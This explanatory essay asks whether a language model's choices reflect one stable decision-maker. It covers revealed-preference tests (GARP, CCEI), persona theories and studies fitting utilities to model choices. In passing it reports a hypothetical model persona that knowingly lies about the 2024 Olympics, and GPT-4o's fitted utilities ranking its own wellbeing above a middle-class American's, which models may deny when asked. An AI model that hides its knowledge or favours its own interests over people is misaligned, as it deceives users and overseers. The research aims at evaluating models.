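# Whether a language model's choices reflect one stable decision-maker

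## Background: inferring preferences from choices, and what a persona is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. In recent years researchers have given these models long series of choices, such as which of two tasks to carry out or how to divide a budget between goods, and have checked whether the answers fit a single set of preferences. Even when they do, it doesn't follow that the model wants things roughly as a person does. Economists built these tests for a shopper or a household, whereas a language model can answer as a helpful assistant in one conversation and as a ruthless trader in the next. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a single chooser made the choices. The *decision-maker* is whatever the researcher assumes to hold the single set of preferences, and a *batch* is the set of choices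 that the researcher analyses together as that decision-maker's.

### Reading a ranking off choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparative evaluation that belongs to an agent. It has the form "A prefers X to Y", where A may be one person or a group, as opposed to "X is better than Y". Nobody can observe an evaluation directly, so economists infer it from behaviour. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) explains that a consumer who takes one bundle of goods when she could also have afforded another has revealed something about how she ranks the two. A *revealed preference* is a ranking inferred from what people choose, as opposed to what they say they prefer. The economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the approach in 1938, wanted to define preferences by choices and drop mental states altogether.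 Most economists did not adopt that view. They now use the method to derive a ranking from observed choices and to check whether any ranking could have produced those choices.

Suppose Ann is filling in a lunch form, and she chooses soup over a sandwich and a sandwich over a salad. We would then expect her to choose soup over salad. This expectation assumes *transitivity*, which means that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. If she chooses salad over soup instead, her choices form a cycle.

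A *utility function* expresses the same idea in numbers. It assigns a number to each dish so that Ann prefers one dish to another exactly when the first has the higher number. Soup 3, sandwich 2 and salad 1 would work for the orderly version of her form, and so would 300, 17 and 4, because only the order matters. No numbers would work for the circular version, because soup's number would have to be higher than itself. Columbia University's *Choice, Preferences and Utility* states that, for any finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete (of any two dishes, one is at least as good as the other) and transitive. Consistency in this literature means little more than that some ranking would have produced all the choices. Tests with prices and budgets use a related condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

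The classic argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C, then B, then A again, leaving her with the same stamp and thirty cents less. The argument also assumes that each swap stays worth some payment to her however many she has already made, which not everyone accepts.

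A choice that looks inconsistent can also have a good reason. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple out of politeness, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Adding the orange changes her choice between the apple and nothing, which violates a standard consistency condition. Her choices make sense because taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. They look inconsistent when both acts are treated as the same option.

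This assumes that Ann made all the ticks on the form. Suppose instead that Ann filled in the first two lines and her colleague Ben filled in the third, and that Ben likes salad best, then soup, then sandwiches. The answers now form a circle, although neither of them has circular preferences. Two people's answers can also look like one person's consistent preferences, as they would have if Ben had answered the soup-or-sandwich line and Ann the other two.

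This hardly matters when one person fills in one form. Ann has the same body and appetite from the first line to the last, and she can remember what she ticked a minute ago. People's preferences do change, through habit, imitation or even blood sugar, but the form takes five minutes and most of these influences take longer. Some psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences when they are asked, so the framing of the question affects the answer. If they are right, Ann's form records preferences less settled than a ranking she had all along, though she is still the one who constructs them.

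Whether a machine can have preferences is a separate dispute. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, so a machine without a mind can at most behave in ways that an observer can interpret as choosing from a ranking. Functionalists attribute preferences wherever doing so helps explain and predict behaviour, which may include machines. Both camps face the problem of the shared form. Even someone who thinks a preference is only a pattern in choices has to decide which choices belong to the pattern, and Ann's and Ben's ticks together make a different pattern from Ann's alone.

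### How a language model comes to answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the core of such a model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 200-token answer takes 200 draws.

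A setting called the *sampling temperature* controls how random the model's choices are. The network gives each candidate token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. If the candidates are "A" and "B" and "A" scores 1 higher, the model answers "A" about 73% of the time at T = 1, about 88% at T = 0.5, and practically always as T approaches zero. A single recorded choice is therefore one random draw, and the same model can answer the same question differently on the next attempt.

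How the researcher asks determines what carries over from one answer to the next. Training fixes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, and answering questions doesn't change them. A *session* is one continuous conversation in which the model continues a text containing every earlier turn, so its first thirty-nine answers can influence the fortieth. A *fresh call* starts with none of those turns, though products with a "memory" paste saved notes into the new text. Ann at her table resembles a session. A hundred fresh calls are more like a hundred forms filled in by people with the same upbringing, none of whom has seen the others' answers. In a consistency test, agreement across fresh calls cannot come from copying earlier answers, as it can in a session, but fresh calls also lack a running conversation that could keep the chooser consistent.

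Even within a session, a language model may have less continuity than a human observer would suppose. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other guesses it. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a dialogue system can give answers that agree with its earlier ones without picking anything, then name an object that fits at the end. If the user regenerates the last reply, the system sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues note that this is easy to fix by having the system write its object down in a hidden monologue, and many current models do write out reasoning before they reply. The example shows only that consistent answers don't require a fixed choice behind them, and the same may be true of consistent preferences.

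A *system prompt* usually precedes the user's first message. It contains instructions from the developer, or from the business that runs the product, and the user normally doesn't see it. Its forerunner was the dialogue prompt, which Shanahan and colleagues describe as a short preamble announcing a conversation with a certain kind of assistant, followed by sample dialogue in that assistant's voice. The model continued the script in character.

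### Who is answering

In the first stage of training, pre-training, a language model learns to predict novels, interviews, forum quarrels and many other kinds of text, which it can't do well without some sense of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants. In the second stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights on dialogues between a user and an assistant until the assistant replies the way the developer wants.

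A *persona* is the character a model answers as, with its own typical traits, values and manner. The *Assistant persona* is the helpful character that a chat model shows by default after post-training. An *assigned role* is a persona set by explicit instruction, such as "you are an economist". The instruction can go in the system prompt or in the user's message. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) puts its instructions in the user's message.

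The idea that the characters have goals and the network has none goes back at least to *Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay by a pseudonymous writer then at the AI safety company Conjecture. janus compared the network to a law of physics. The same law governs a rock and people with opposite goals, and the same network can generate characters who want incompatible things. janus called the network the *simulator* and the characters *simulacra*. Simulacra are short-lived, because when the scene in the text changes, one can vanish and another take its place. Earlier writing on artificial agents had mostly equated the trained system with the agent that acts. janus pointed out that this was an assumption, that it had felt too natural to need a defence, and that it fails for language models. Reading a lunch form as Ann's because her name is at the top relies on much the same assumption.

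Shanahan and colleagues recast the idea as role play. They first compared a dialogue system to an actor, who studies one part in advance, then revised the comparison to an improviser who has not settled on a part. The system maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new turn narrows or shifts that distribution. A user can therefore lead it, knowingly or not, into a role that its designers never intended. They argue that the simulator has no hidden self with an agenda or preferences of its own, and that it is "role-play all the way down". If they are right, a batch of choices can at best reveal the apparent preferences of a character.

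Both accounts describe models before post-training (Shanahan and colleagues explicitly limit theirs to these), but most of the systems people use are post-trained chat models. The accounts probably overstate how loosely a chat model picks its character. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report a growing recognition that the simulator picture understates how much personas matter to how models work, and a shift towards the view that a model by default predicts one character, the helpful assistant.

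Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, state that newer view most explicitly. They argue that pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, and that post-training works like evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Each training example strengthens the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that reply and weakens the others. This would explain some odd experimental results. For example, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it had learned that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century, not just which bird names to use.

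This account doesn't quite supply the single decision-maker that the tests need. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, post-training still yields a distribution over Assistant personas, and both chance and the conversation's text affect which one appears. The paper expressly declines to claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona across contexts. A hundred fresh calls would then be a hundred draws from a range of Assistants. The range may be so narrow that the differences don't matter, but that has to be measured.

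Marks and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which the switch between personas is hidden. A developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it could play Alice for most questions and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's knowledge stops in 2020, so he is sincere when he says he doesn't know. The two arrangements may look the same from outside. If the same can happen with choices, a batch covering many topics could include choices from both personas even if the instructions never change.

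Marks and colleagues call their discussion informal and say they are unsure how completely the Assistant persona explains what a chat model does. It is still disputed whether anything behind the persona has aims of its own. There is stronger evidence that instructions can change the preferences a model displays. Gilg and colleagues had a model choose between tasks, both as the default Assistant and under an instruction to be evil, and computed a score for how strongly it favoured each task. The two sets of scores correlated at −0.146, which is closer to unrelated than to opposite, so the Assistant's scores would have been almost no help in predicting the evil persona's. An evil persona is an extreme case, but the model's weights were the same both times.

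Sharing a set of weights or a product name isn't enough to show that 100 choices collected from a model belong to one decision-maker. A developer who reports that a model ranks human safety above its own survival has measured one persona in one setting, and the finding offers little protection if a persona with other priorities appears in use. A bank that lets a model rank loan applications because it did well on a consistency test needs the same decision-maker to be present under the bank's own system prompt. Beckmann and Butlin point out that, if AI systems have welfare at all, nobody can work out whether they deserve protection without first identifying the entity that might be harmed.

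## Budget tests and the assumption of one chooser

Each answer on Ann's lunch form ranked only two dishes. A researcher can learn more from one answer when goods have prices, because a shopper who spends her budget on one combination of goods turns down every other combination she could have afforded. Twenty-five purchases at different prices form 300 pairs, and any pair may contain a contradiction.

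### From prices to a forbidden cycle

Suppose an office gives a coffee drinker 10 to spend on coffee and tea on each of two days. On Monday a coffee costs 1 and a tea costs 2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed. He doesn't want tea, so he buys ten coffees on Monday and five on Tuesday. Economists call a combination of goods a *bundle*. With coffees written first, his bundles are (10, 0) and (5, 0).

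Observation t consists of the prices pₜ and the chosen bundle xₜ. The bundle costs pₜ · xₜ, which is each quantity times its price, added up. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* defines the chosen bundle xₜ as *directly revealed preferred* to another bundle x if x would have cost no more at the same prices, so that pₜ · xₜ ≥ pₜ · x. The preference is strict if x would have cost less. The coffee drinker's (10, 0) is strictly directly revealed preferred to (5, 0), because five coffees would have cost him only 5 on Monday. But (5, 0) is not directly revealed preferred to (10, 0), because ten coffees cost 20 on Tuesday.

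These comparisons can also form chains. If Monday's bundle is directly revealed preferred to Tuesday's, and Tuesday's to Wednesday's, then Monday's is *revealed preferred* to Wednesday's, even if Wednesday's bundle was too expensive to buy on Monday.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles of revealed preference that contain a strict step. If xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then xₛ must not be strictly directly revealed preferred to xₜ. A shopper who has shown she likes xₜ at least as much as xₛ should never buy xₛ on a day when xₜ was cheaper. Cycles without a strict step are allowed, because a shopper may buy either of two equally good bundles when they cost the same.

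Economists care about these cycles because of a theorem that Afriat published in 1967. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the version that applies to a finite set of observations. The choices satisfy GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave utility function U, for which more is better, such that:

xₜ maximises U(x) among all x with pₜ · x ≤ pₜ · xₜ, for every t.

The prices and the chosen bundle carry a subscript t, so they can change from one observation to the next. U has no subscript, so the theorem is about whether one function fits every observation in the batch. (The requirement that more is better keeps the question from being trivial. Someone indifferent between all bundles could choose anything without contradiction.)

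A computer can check the same thing by looking for numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0, one of each per observation, that satisfy uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair s and t. Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle chosen at t, and λₜ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the chooser at that moment. The value of money may differ between observations, but all the utilities must be on a single scale.

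*The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*, a study in which women chose between combinations of milk and cookies, gives the usual interpretation. Subjects who violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) cannot be maximising any single, stable goal, while those who obey it can be described as pursuing one. Each woman made her own choices in a laboratory, so it is fairly safe to draw conclusions about her from them.

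### Two choosers in one batch

A tea drinker who never wants coffee buys five teas on Monday and ten on Tuesday. She is consistent for the same reason as the coffee drinker. Suppose the two share an account, and a researcher sees only what the account bought.

| Monday, prices (1, 2) | Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | GARP | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinker: (10, 0) | Coffee drinker: (5, 0) | passes | 1 |
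| Tea drinker: (0, 5) | Tea drinker: (0, 10) | passes | 1 |
| Tea drinker: (0, 5) | Coffee drinker: (5, 0) | fails | 0.5 |
| Coffee drinker: (10, 0) | Tea drinker: (0, 10) | passes | 1 |

In the batch that fails, the account bought five teas for 10 on Monday when five coffees would have cost 5, so (0, 5) is strictly directly revealed preferred to (5, 0). On Tuesday it bought five coffees for 10 when five teas would have cost 5, which gives the opposite ranking. Afriat's inequalities for the two days also contradict each other. They require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −5λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −5λ₂, and adding the two gives 0 ≤ −5(λ₁ + λ₂), which no positive λ₁ and λ₂ can satisfy.

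The last column gives the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how severe the violation is. To compute it, the researcher picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts xₜ as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost no more than e times the money spent, pₜ · xₛ ≤ e · pₜ · xₜ. Lowering e first discards the comparisons in which the two bundles cost nearly the same. The CCEI is the largest e at which no forbidden cycle remains. In the failing batch, the rejected bundle cost half the budget on both days, so the cycle remains until e falls to 0.5.

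According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a CCEI below 1 can be read as the decision-maker wasting a share of the budget, up to 1 − CCEI, through inconsistent choices. On that reading, up to half the account's money was wasted. But the tea drinker got as much tea as Monday's prices allowed, and the coffee drinker got as much coffee as Tuesday's prices allowed. There is waste only if we assume that one shopper made both purchases.

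The batch in the table's last row is more worrying, because nothing about it looks wrong. Ten coffees would have cost 20 on Tuesday, and so would ten teas on Monday, so neither bundle was affordable when the other was chosen and there is nothing to compare. *Ever since Ellsberg* discusses a pair of choices with this feature and correctly concludes that they are consistent with utility maximisation. The function U = coffees + teas would produce exactly these purchases, but it describes someone who wants as many cups as possible and doesn't care whether they are coffee or tea. Neither drinker is like that. A researcher who relied on the fitted function would expect the account to buy coffee whenever coffee is cheaper, and would be wrong the first time the tea drinker bought something on such a day.

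Whether a longer batch would reveal that there are two shoppers depends on how they take turns. If they toss a coin for each purchase, a batch of 25 purchases at widely varying prices will almost certainly contain a violation. But if the coffee drinker shops whenever coffee is cheaper and the tea drinker whenever tea is cheaper, every purchase maximises the number of cups, and the batch passes the test however long it is. A language model could switch between choosers in this second way. In the hypothetical case that Marks and colleagues describe, the topic of the question determines whether Alice or Bob replies.

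Pooling can also produce a failure when only one person is choosing. In *For Love or Reward?*, an experiment on giving, people gave money to a parent and to a stranger. Their GARP violations were small when the researchers analysed the two kinds of giving separately and much more severe when they pooled the two. The same people made both sets of choices, but they cared who received the money, and the pooled analysis treated every recipient as the same good. So when a pooled batch fails, we can't tell from the batch alone whether there were two choosers, one chooser responding to something the analyst left out, or one chooser who was inconsistent.

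### What beating a random chooser rules out

Passing the test means little if almost anyone would pass. The usual safeguard, which Bronars proposed in 1987, is to simulate choosers who pick a random point on each budget line and count how many violate GARP. In the two-budget example, a random chooser fails only if she buys at most 3⅓ coffees on Monday and at most 3⅓ teas on Tuesday. Each has a probability of one third, so she fails one time in nine. Two budgets are far too few, but the test gets much harder to pass by luck as more are added. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* reports a mean CCEI of only 0.60 for 25,000 simulated choosers.

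The comparison is with someone who has no preferences, so it doesn't rule out two people with different preferences, or a very simple habit. Someone who always spends half the money on each good, whatever the prices, passes every budget test with a CCEI of 1, because maximising U = coffees × teas would lead to the same choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms, too, choose as if they were maximising utility. It notes that this kind of consistency neither requires nor proves any reasoning. The consistency also doesn't show how many decision-makers were involved.

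### GPT-3.5 as "a human decision maker"

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at prices that varied at random. They did 100 runs in each of four domains. In the risk domain, the goods were two assets, only one of which would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. In the time domain, they were money today and money in a month. In the social domain, they were money for oneself and money for a stranger. In the food domain, they were meat and tomatoes.

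GPT-3.5 did not violate GARP in 95 runs for risk, 89 for time, 81 for social choices and 92 for food. Its mean CCEI was at least 0.997 in every domain, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people in a parallel experiment with a representative American sample. Among simulated random choosers, 99.9% violated GARP. The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted imply that GPT-3.5 moved points towards whichever good was cheaper, rather than just splitting them evenly.

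Comparing the runs with each other gives better evidence for a single decision-maker. The preference parameters fitted to separate runs were much closer together than those fitted to different people. *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and Liu, 2025), a later summary of the study, describes the patterns as highly similar across repetitions. The baseline runs used a temperature of 0, which should narrow the spread. Raising the temperature to 0.5 and to 1 widened the spread of some parameters but did not significantly change their averages or the CCEI. Under one fixed prompt, then, the runs look like the work of one chooser, or of several so similar that the difference hardly matters.

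The system message told the model to act as "a human decision maker" and to find the solutions it liked most. Chen and colleagues also required an answer in every round, because otherwise the model might reply that an AI language model cannot make its own decisions. The results therefore describe GPT-3.5 playing an unspecified human, and they may not carry over to the Assistant persona, which was apparently inclined to decline the task.

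In further runs, the researchers described the decision maker as male or female, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, or Asian or African American. None of these labels changed the CCEI or the fitted preferences, whereas both varied with demographics in earlier studies of people. Chen and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring about bias, but they also note that efforts to prevent problematic outputs may have flattened the differences. A simpler reading is that the labels barely changed the character the model played, since it invested the same way as a young child as it did in other roles. The finding is therefore not evidence that a batch would stay consistent if the persona really changed.

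Rewording the prices lowered the scores substantially. The baseline questions stated how much one point would buy. When the questions instead stated how many points one unit would cost, with the budgets unchanged, the mean CCEI fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.698 for social choices and 0.894 for food. In the social domain, 88% of runs scored below 0.9. Offering eleven fixed options instead of a free allocation also lowered the means, to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores fell too, but by less.

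Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as an even split when the prices were unfamiliar, or all or nothing when it saw a list. An exact even split can't be the whole explanation, because it would have scored 1. The assigned role was the same as before, and the low scores don't require a second chooser, but they show that the high scores depended on how the question was asked.

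### One prompt, one session, or fresh calls

It is harder to tell whether the model could see its earlier answers. Chen and colleagues write that they sent the 25 rounds "continuously, without interruption", which could mean one long message or a series of messages. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper that shares two authors with the GPT-3.5 study, classifies that study as *single-turn*, meaning that all the questions went into one prompt. If so, the model could see its earlier allocations as it wrote each new one, and some of the consistency may come from copying them.

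Wang and colleagues compared this single-prompt format with a session in which the questions arrived one at a time and the earlier dialogue stayed visible. They tested four models, with 100 runs per condition. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 in both formats. The two small models did much worse when they had to answer all the questions at once. On the risk questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.953 to 0.841 and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.980 to 0.739. They suggest that the single prompt leaves less room for step-by-step reasoning.

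Both formats let the model see what it has already chosen, so the near-perfect scores of the larger models don't show whether their choices would be consistent if each budget were presented in a fresh call. Wang and colleagues recommend the session format because it resembles the way people take such tests. That makes sense for comparing models with people, but it leaves out fresh calls, which are the harder test of whether there is a stable chooser in the first place.

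The same paper also tried fourteen assigned roles, including various occupations. Not one of 112 comparisons showed a significant change in CCEI. In a separate set of games, however, the roles changed the models' decisions in about 36% of 280 comparisons. They mattered most when the model had to name the lowest offer it would accept from another player, where just over half of the comparisons showed a change. Roles can therefore leave consistency alone while changing what a model chooses, at least across these different tasks. The coffee drinker and the tea drinker both score 1 as well. Two high scores give no licence to merge the batches behind them. (The effect of roles on consistency is itself in dispute: Andrews cites an experiment by Wen in which expert roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP.)

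### A looser test with moral questions

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the budget test to moral opinions instead of goods. Seror asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. Answers ran from 0 to 5. Each model then completed 161 rounds, choosing one set of five answers from a list of 100 in each round. Every set on the list satisfied a budget-like constraint, so changing one answer forced a change in the others. The constraint varied from round to round, as prices do in a test with goods.

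Because the lists are short, a model with perfectly stable views may not find its best set among the 100 on offer, and may then violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's consistency score with the scores of many artificial batches, generated by choosing at random from the same lists. Full compliance with GARP was not required. Two models scored higher than 99% of their random batches, five more scored higher than 95%, and another two scored higher than 90%. The other thirty did not reach 90%.

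If all 39 models chose purely at random, about 5% of them, or roughly two, would still beat 95% of the random batches. Seven models did. Some of them probably do choose systematically, but one or two may have passed by luck. One of the seven is Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, which is some reason for caution.

Even a genuine pass is weaker evidence here than in the budget tests on GPT-3.5, because it shows that a model's answers were more orderly than random ones, not that one utility function fits them all. Seror acknowledges that the models do not strictly satisfy GARP and that this limits what the fitted utilities can show. Those utilities mostly place the ideal answer near the middle of the scale, so some of the order might come from a habit of staying near the middle. Seror then pooled answers from different models and sorted them into several types, which drops the assumption of a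 single utility function.

### What fixing the role can and cannot do

Some work from 2026 tests choices without budgets. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models menus of financial assets, each described by its expected return and risk, and required them to answer with a single token. The instructions didn't specify how to weigh return against risk, so the study measured each model's default choices rather than how it plays a described investor. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and every model was averse to risk, though to different degrees.

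The strength of the preferences could shift when an option moved to another place in the menu, or when the researchers added a third asset that was plainly worse than one of the others. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, and that this instability shows up in choices only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options.

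Andrews proposes using GARP to test and train models. A developer could generate thousands of artificial budgets, have a model spend them, and compute the CCEI without anyone having to judge which purchases were correct. During training, the developer could penalise the model by 1 − CCEI. GARP is attractive for this because it is both necessary and sufficient for choices to be consistent with maximising some utility function. Once a batch passes, no further test of the same choices can show that they are inconsistent with this. Andrews notes that the utility function might still be a terrible one.

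*Revealed Rationality* also addresses who is choosing. Budget tests look for consistency in a batch of choices "attributed to a single agent", and Andrews finds it unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree at all. The paper recommends fixing one role or persona for each batch and testing only within that batch. This would separate the coffee drinker's purchases from the tea drinker's when an instruction determines who is shopping, but it would not help if the persona changed without an instruction, as happens with Alice and Bob.

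The CCEI can equal 1 even though GARP fails, when a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random removes this flaw, provided that the model spends its whole budget and that each choice depends only on the prices and income in its own question. The second condition holds when each question is asked in a fresh call, but it may fail when several questions share a session, because earlier questions can affect later choices.

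Batches that mix answers from different choosers would do more damage in training than in a one-off evaluation. If the tea drinker answered Monday's question and the coffee drinker answered Tuesday's, the penalty would be 0.5, and training would try to correct a contradiction that neither had made. If they answered in the opposite order, the penalty would be zero, and the developer would get no signal that the model had switched.

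## Pairwise choices and fitted utilities

Many things that researchers want a model to rank, such as the discovery of a new species in the Amazon, don't come in amounts that can be priced, as coffee, tea and money do. For these, researchers use the format of Ann's lunch form and ask the model which of two options it prefers, often many thousands of times. They then estimate a *fitted utility* for each option, a number chosen so that the differences between the numbers predict how often the model picks one option over another. A single contradiction violates GARP, but researchers who fit utilities expect some contradictions and measure how well one set of numbers accounts for the answers despite them.

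### From counts to one number per option

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) followed the usual procedure with 144 short scenarios about AI tutors, having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answer each of the 10,296 possible pairs with only "A" or "B". In one scenario, the tutor shows several examples and lets the learner look for the pattern. In another, it explains the rule first. GPT-5.1 saw every pair ten times, with five in each order because models sometimes favour a letter whatever it stands for. If it picked scenario x over scenario y in seven of the ten answers, the recorded preference for x over y was 0.7.

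A *Thurstonian model*, named after L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927, turns these shares into utilities. It treats the utility of an option o as a fresh random draw on every occasion, from a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The option with the higher draw wins, so the probability that x beats y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 1, x wins about 76% of the time. The software adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

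The *Bradley–Terry model* is simpler. Each option has one number u and no variance of its own:

P(x over y) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y)))

A difference of 1 gives x about 73% of the choices.

The randomness in both models is usually read as one chooser's slight inconsistency from one occasion to the next. In a language model, random token sampling is an obvious source of this inconsistency. But the fit can't separate its effect from that of any other unrecorded factor that varied between calls. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a factor *hidden context*. In their study of chatbots trained on people's ratings, hidden context may be a lapse in one rater's judgement or a change of rater, and their mathematics treats the two alike. A persona that changes from call to call would be hidden context too. Both models fit only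 one set of utilities, so they count all disagreement between repetitions as noise around that set.

### Two firm rankings that pass for one mild one

Suppose a model answers 60% of calls as a persona that ranks A over B over C, and the other 40% as a persona with the reverse ranking. Each persona always chooses according to its ranking, and every pair comes up equally often.

| Pair | First persona (60%) | Second persona (40%) | Share in the batch | Bradley–Terry prediction |
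|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | always A | always B | 60% A | 57% A |
| B or C | always B | always C | 60% B | 57% B |
| A or C | always A | always C | 60% A | 63% A |

We get the last column by setting B's utility at 0, A's at d and C's at −d. The best fit makes A's predicted wins match its observed wins, so 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵈ) = 0.6 + 0.6, which gives d ≈ 0.27. (This fit omits *regularisation*, a common adjustment that pulls all the utilities towards zero.) These utilities predict every majority correctly, and the majorities contain no cycle. A researcher would conclude that the model mildly prefers A to B and B to C, although no decision-maker in the mixture has a mild preference.

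The predictions are slightly off because odds multiply in a Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B at 3 to 2, and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A should beat C at 9 to 4, which is 69%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that choices follow the model exactly only if each option can be given one positive number so that the ratio of any two options' numbers equals the odds between them. Otherwise the fit returns the nearest probabilities that have this form, giving more weight to pairs that come up more often, so the researcher's selection of pairs affects the result. If A and C were hardly ever compared, the same two personas would produce predictions close to 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 69% for A over C.

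Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when all pairs are equally common, the fitted utilities rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. Here the scores are 60%, 50% and 40%. The compromise is therefore the result of a vote between the two personas, in which the first persona's preferences prevailed.

A Thurstonian fit can come closer to the counts because each option may have its own variance. If A's utility varies widely, while B's and C's hardly vary and B's mean is slightly above C's, all three predictions can be arbitrarily close to 60%. The fit would then be almost perfect, but it would describe a chooser who is undecided about A, and neither persona is.

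More answers to the same questions wouldn't help. A single chooser who ranks A over B over C, but answers against that ranking 40% of the time on every pair, produces the same three shares. So do five personas who each answer a fifth of the calls and each hold a different ranking, covering every possible one except C over B over A. All these batches also satisfy the triangle inequality, a condition that any mixture of rankings has to meet. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on training models from human preferences, reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden types among them, and researchers need rankings of three or more options. In the example, asking for a full ranking would produce only as many different answers as there are personas, two or five.

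Results from real batches limit how often a second persona could have been answering. If one persona answered 60% of the calls and an opposed one answered 40%, the recorded majority over ten repetitions per pair would be wrong about 17% of the time and tied about 20% of the time, which would produce cycles in the preferences. Autenrieth reports that 99.78% of sampled triples were transitive and that the fitted utilities predicted the majority choice in 92.79% of cases, so an opposed persona can't have been answering 40% of those calls.

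A second persona could have been answering 10% of the time. Even if it disagreed with the main one about everything, the transitivity score would be nearly perfect, because chance almost never overturns a 90/10 majority. The only trace would be raw shares near 90% instead of 100%, which the fit would count as noise.

### Coherence across 500 outcomes

Autenrieth took the procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to 23 chat models, 18 open and five proprietary. The options were 500 one-line outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid striking the Earth. The researchers asked most questions ten times at a temperature of 1 and averaged over both orders of the options. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them, starting with a random selection. They then fitted the utilities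 and concentrated on pairs that looked close and had few comparisons so far.

They measured coherence in three ways. The first was decisiveness, or how far a model's answers to the same pair departed from an even split. The second was the probability that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. The third was how often the fitted utilities predicted the preferred option in pairs held out of the fit. All three improved with scale, and in the largest models the probability of a cycle fell below 1%.

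Decisiveness is the most informative of these about who is choosing. If two personas disagree about a pair and the rarer one answers 40% of calls, the share for the favourite can't rise above 60%, however firm they both are. The more decisive a large model is, the less often opposed personas can be taking turns at random. Average decisiveness over many pairs can still be high if they do so on only a minority of questions. Decisiveness also doesn't rule out personas that switch depending on the question. In the case of Alice and Bob, the same question always brings out the same persona, so the repeated answers agree.

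Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to compute exchange rates. For a good X, such as lives saved in a given country, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities N:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Setting two such curves equal shows how many units of one good match a given number of another. In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, roughly ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. The researchers consider the method valuable because direct questions to the same model may produce denials of such rankings.

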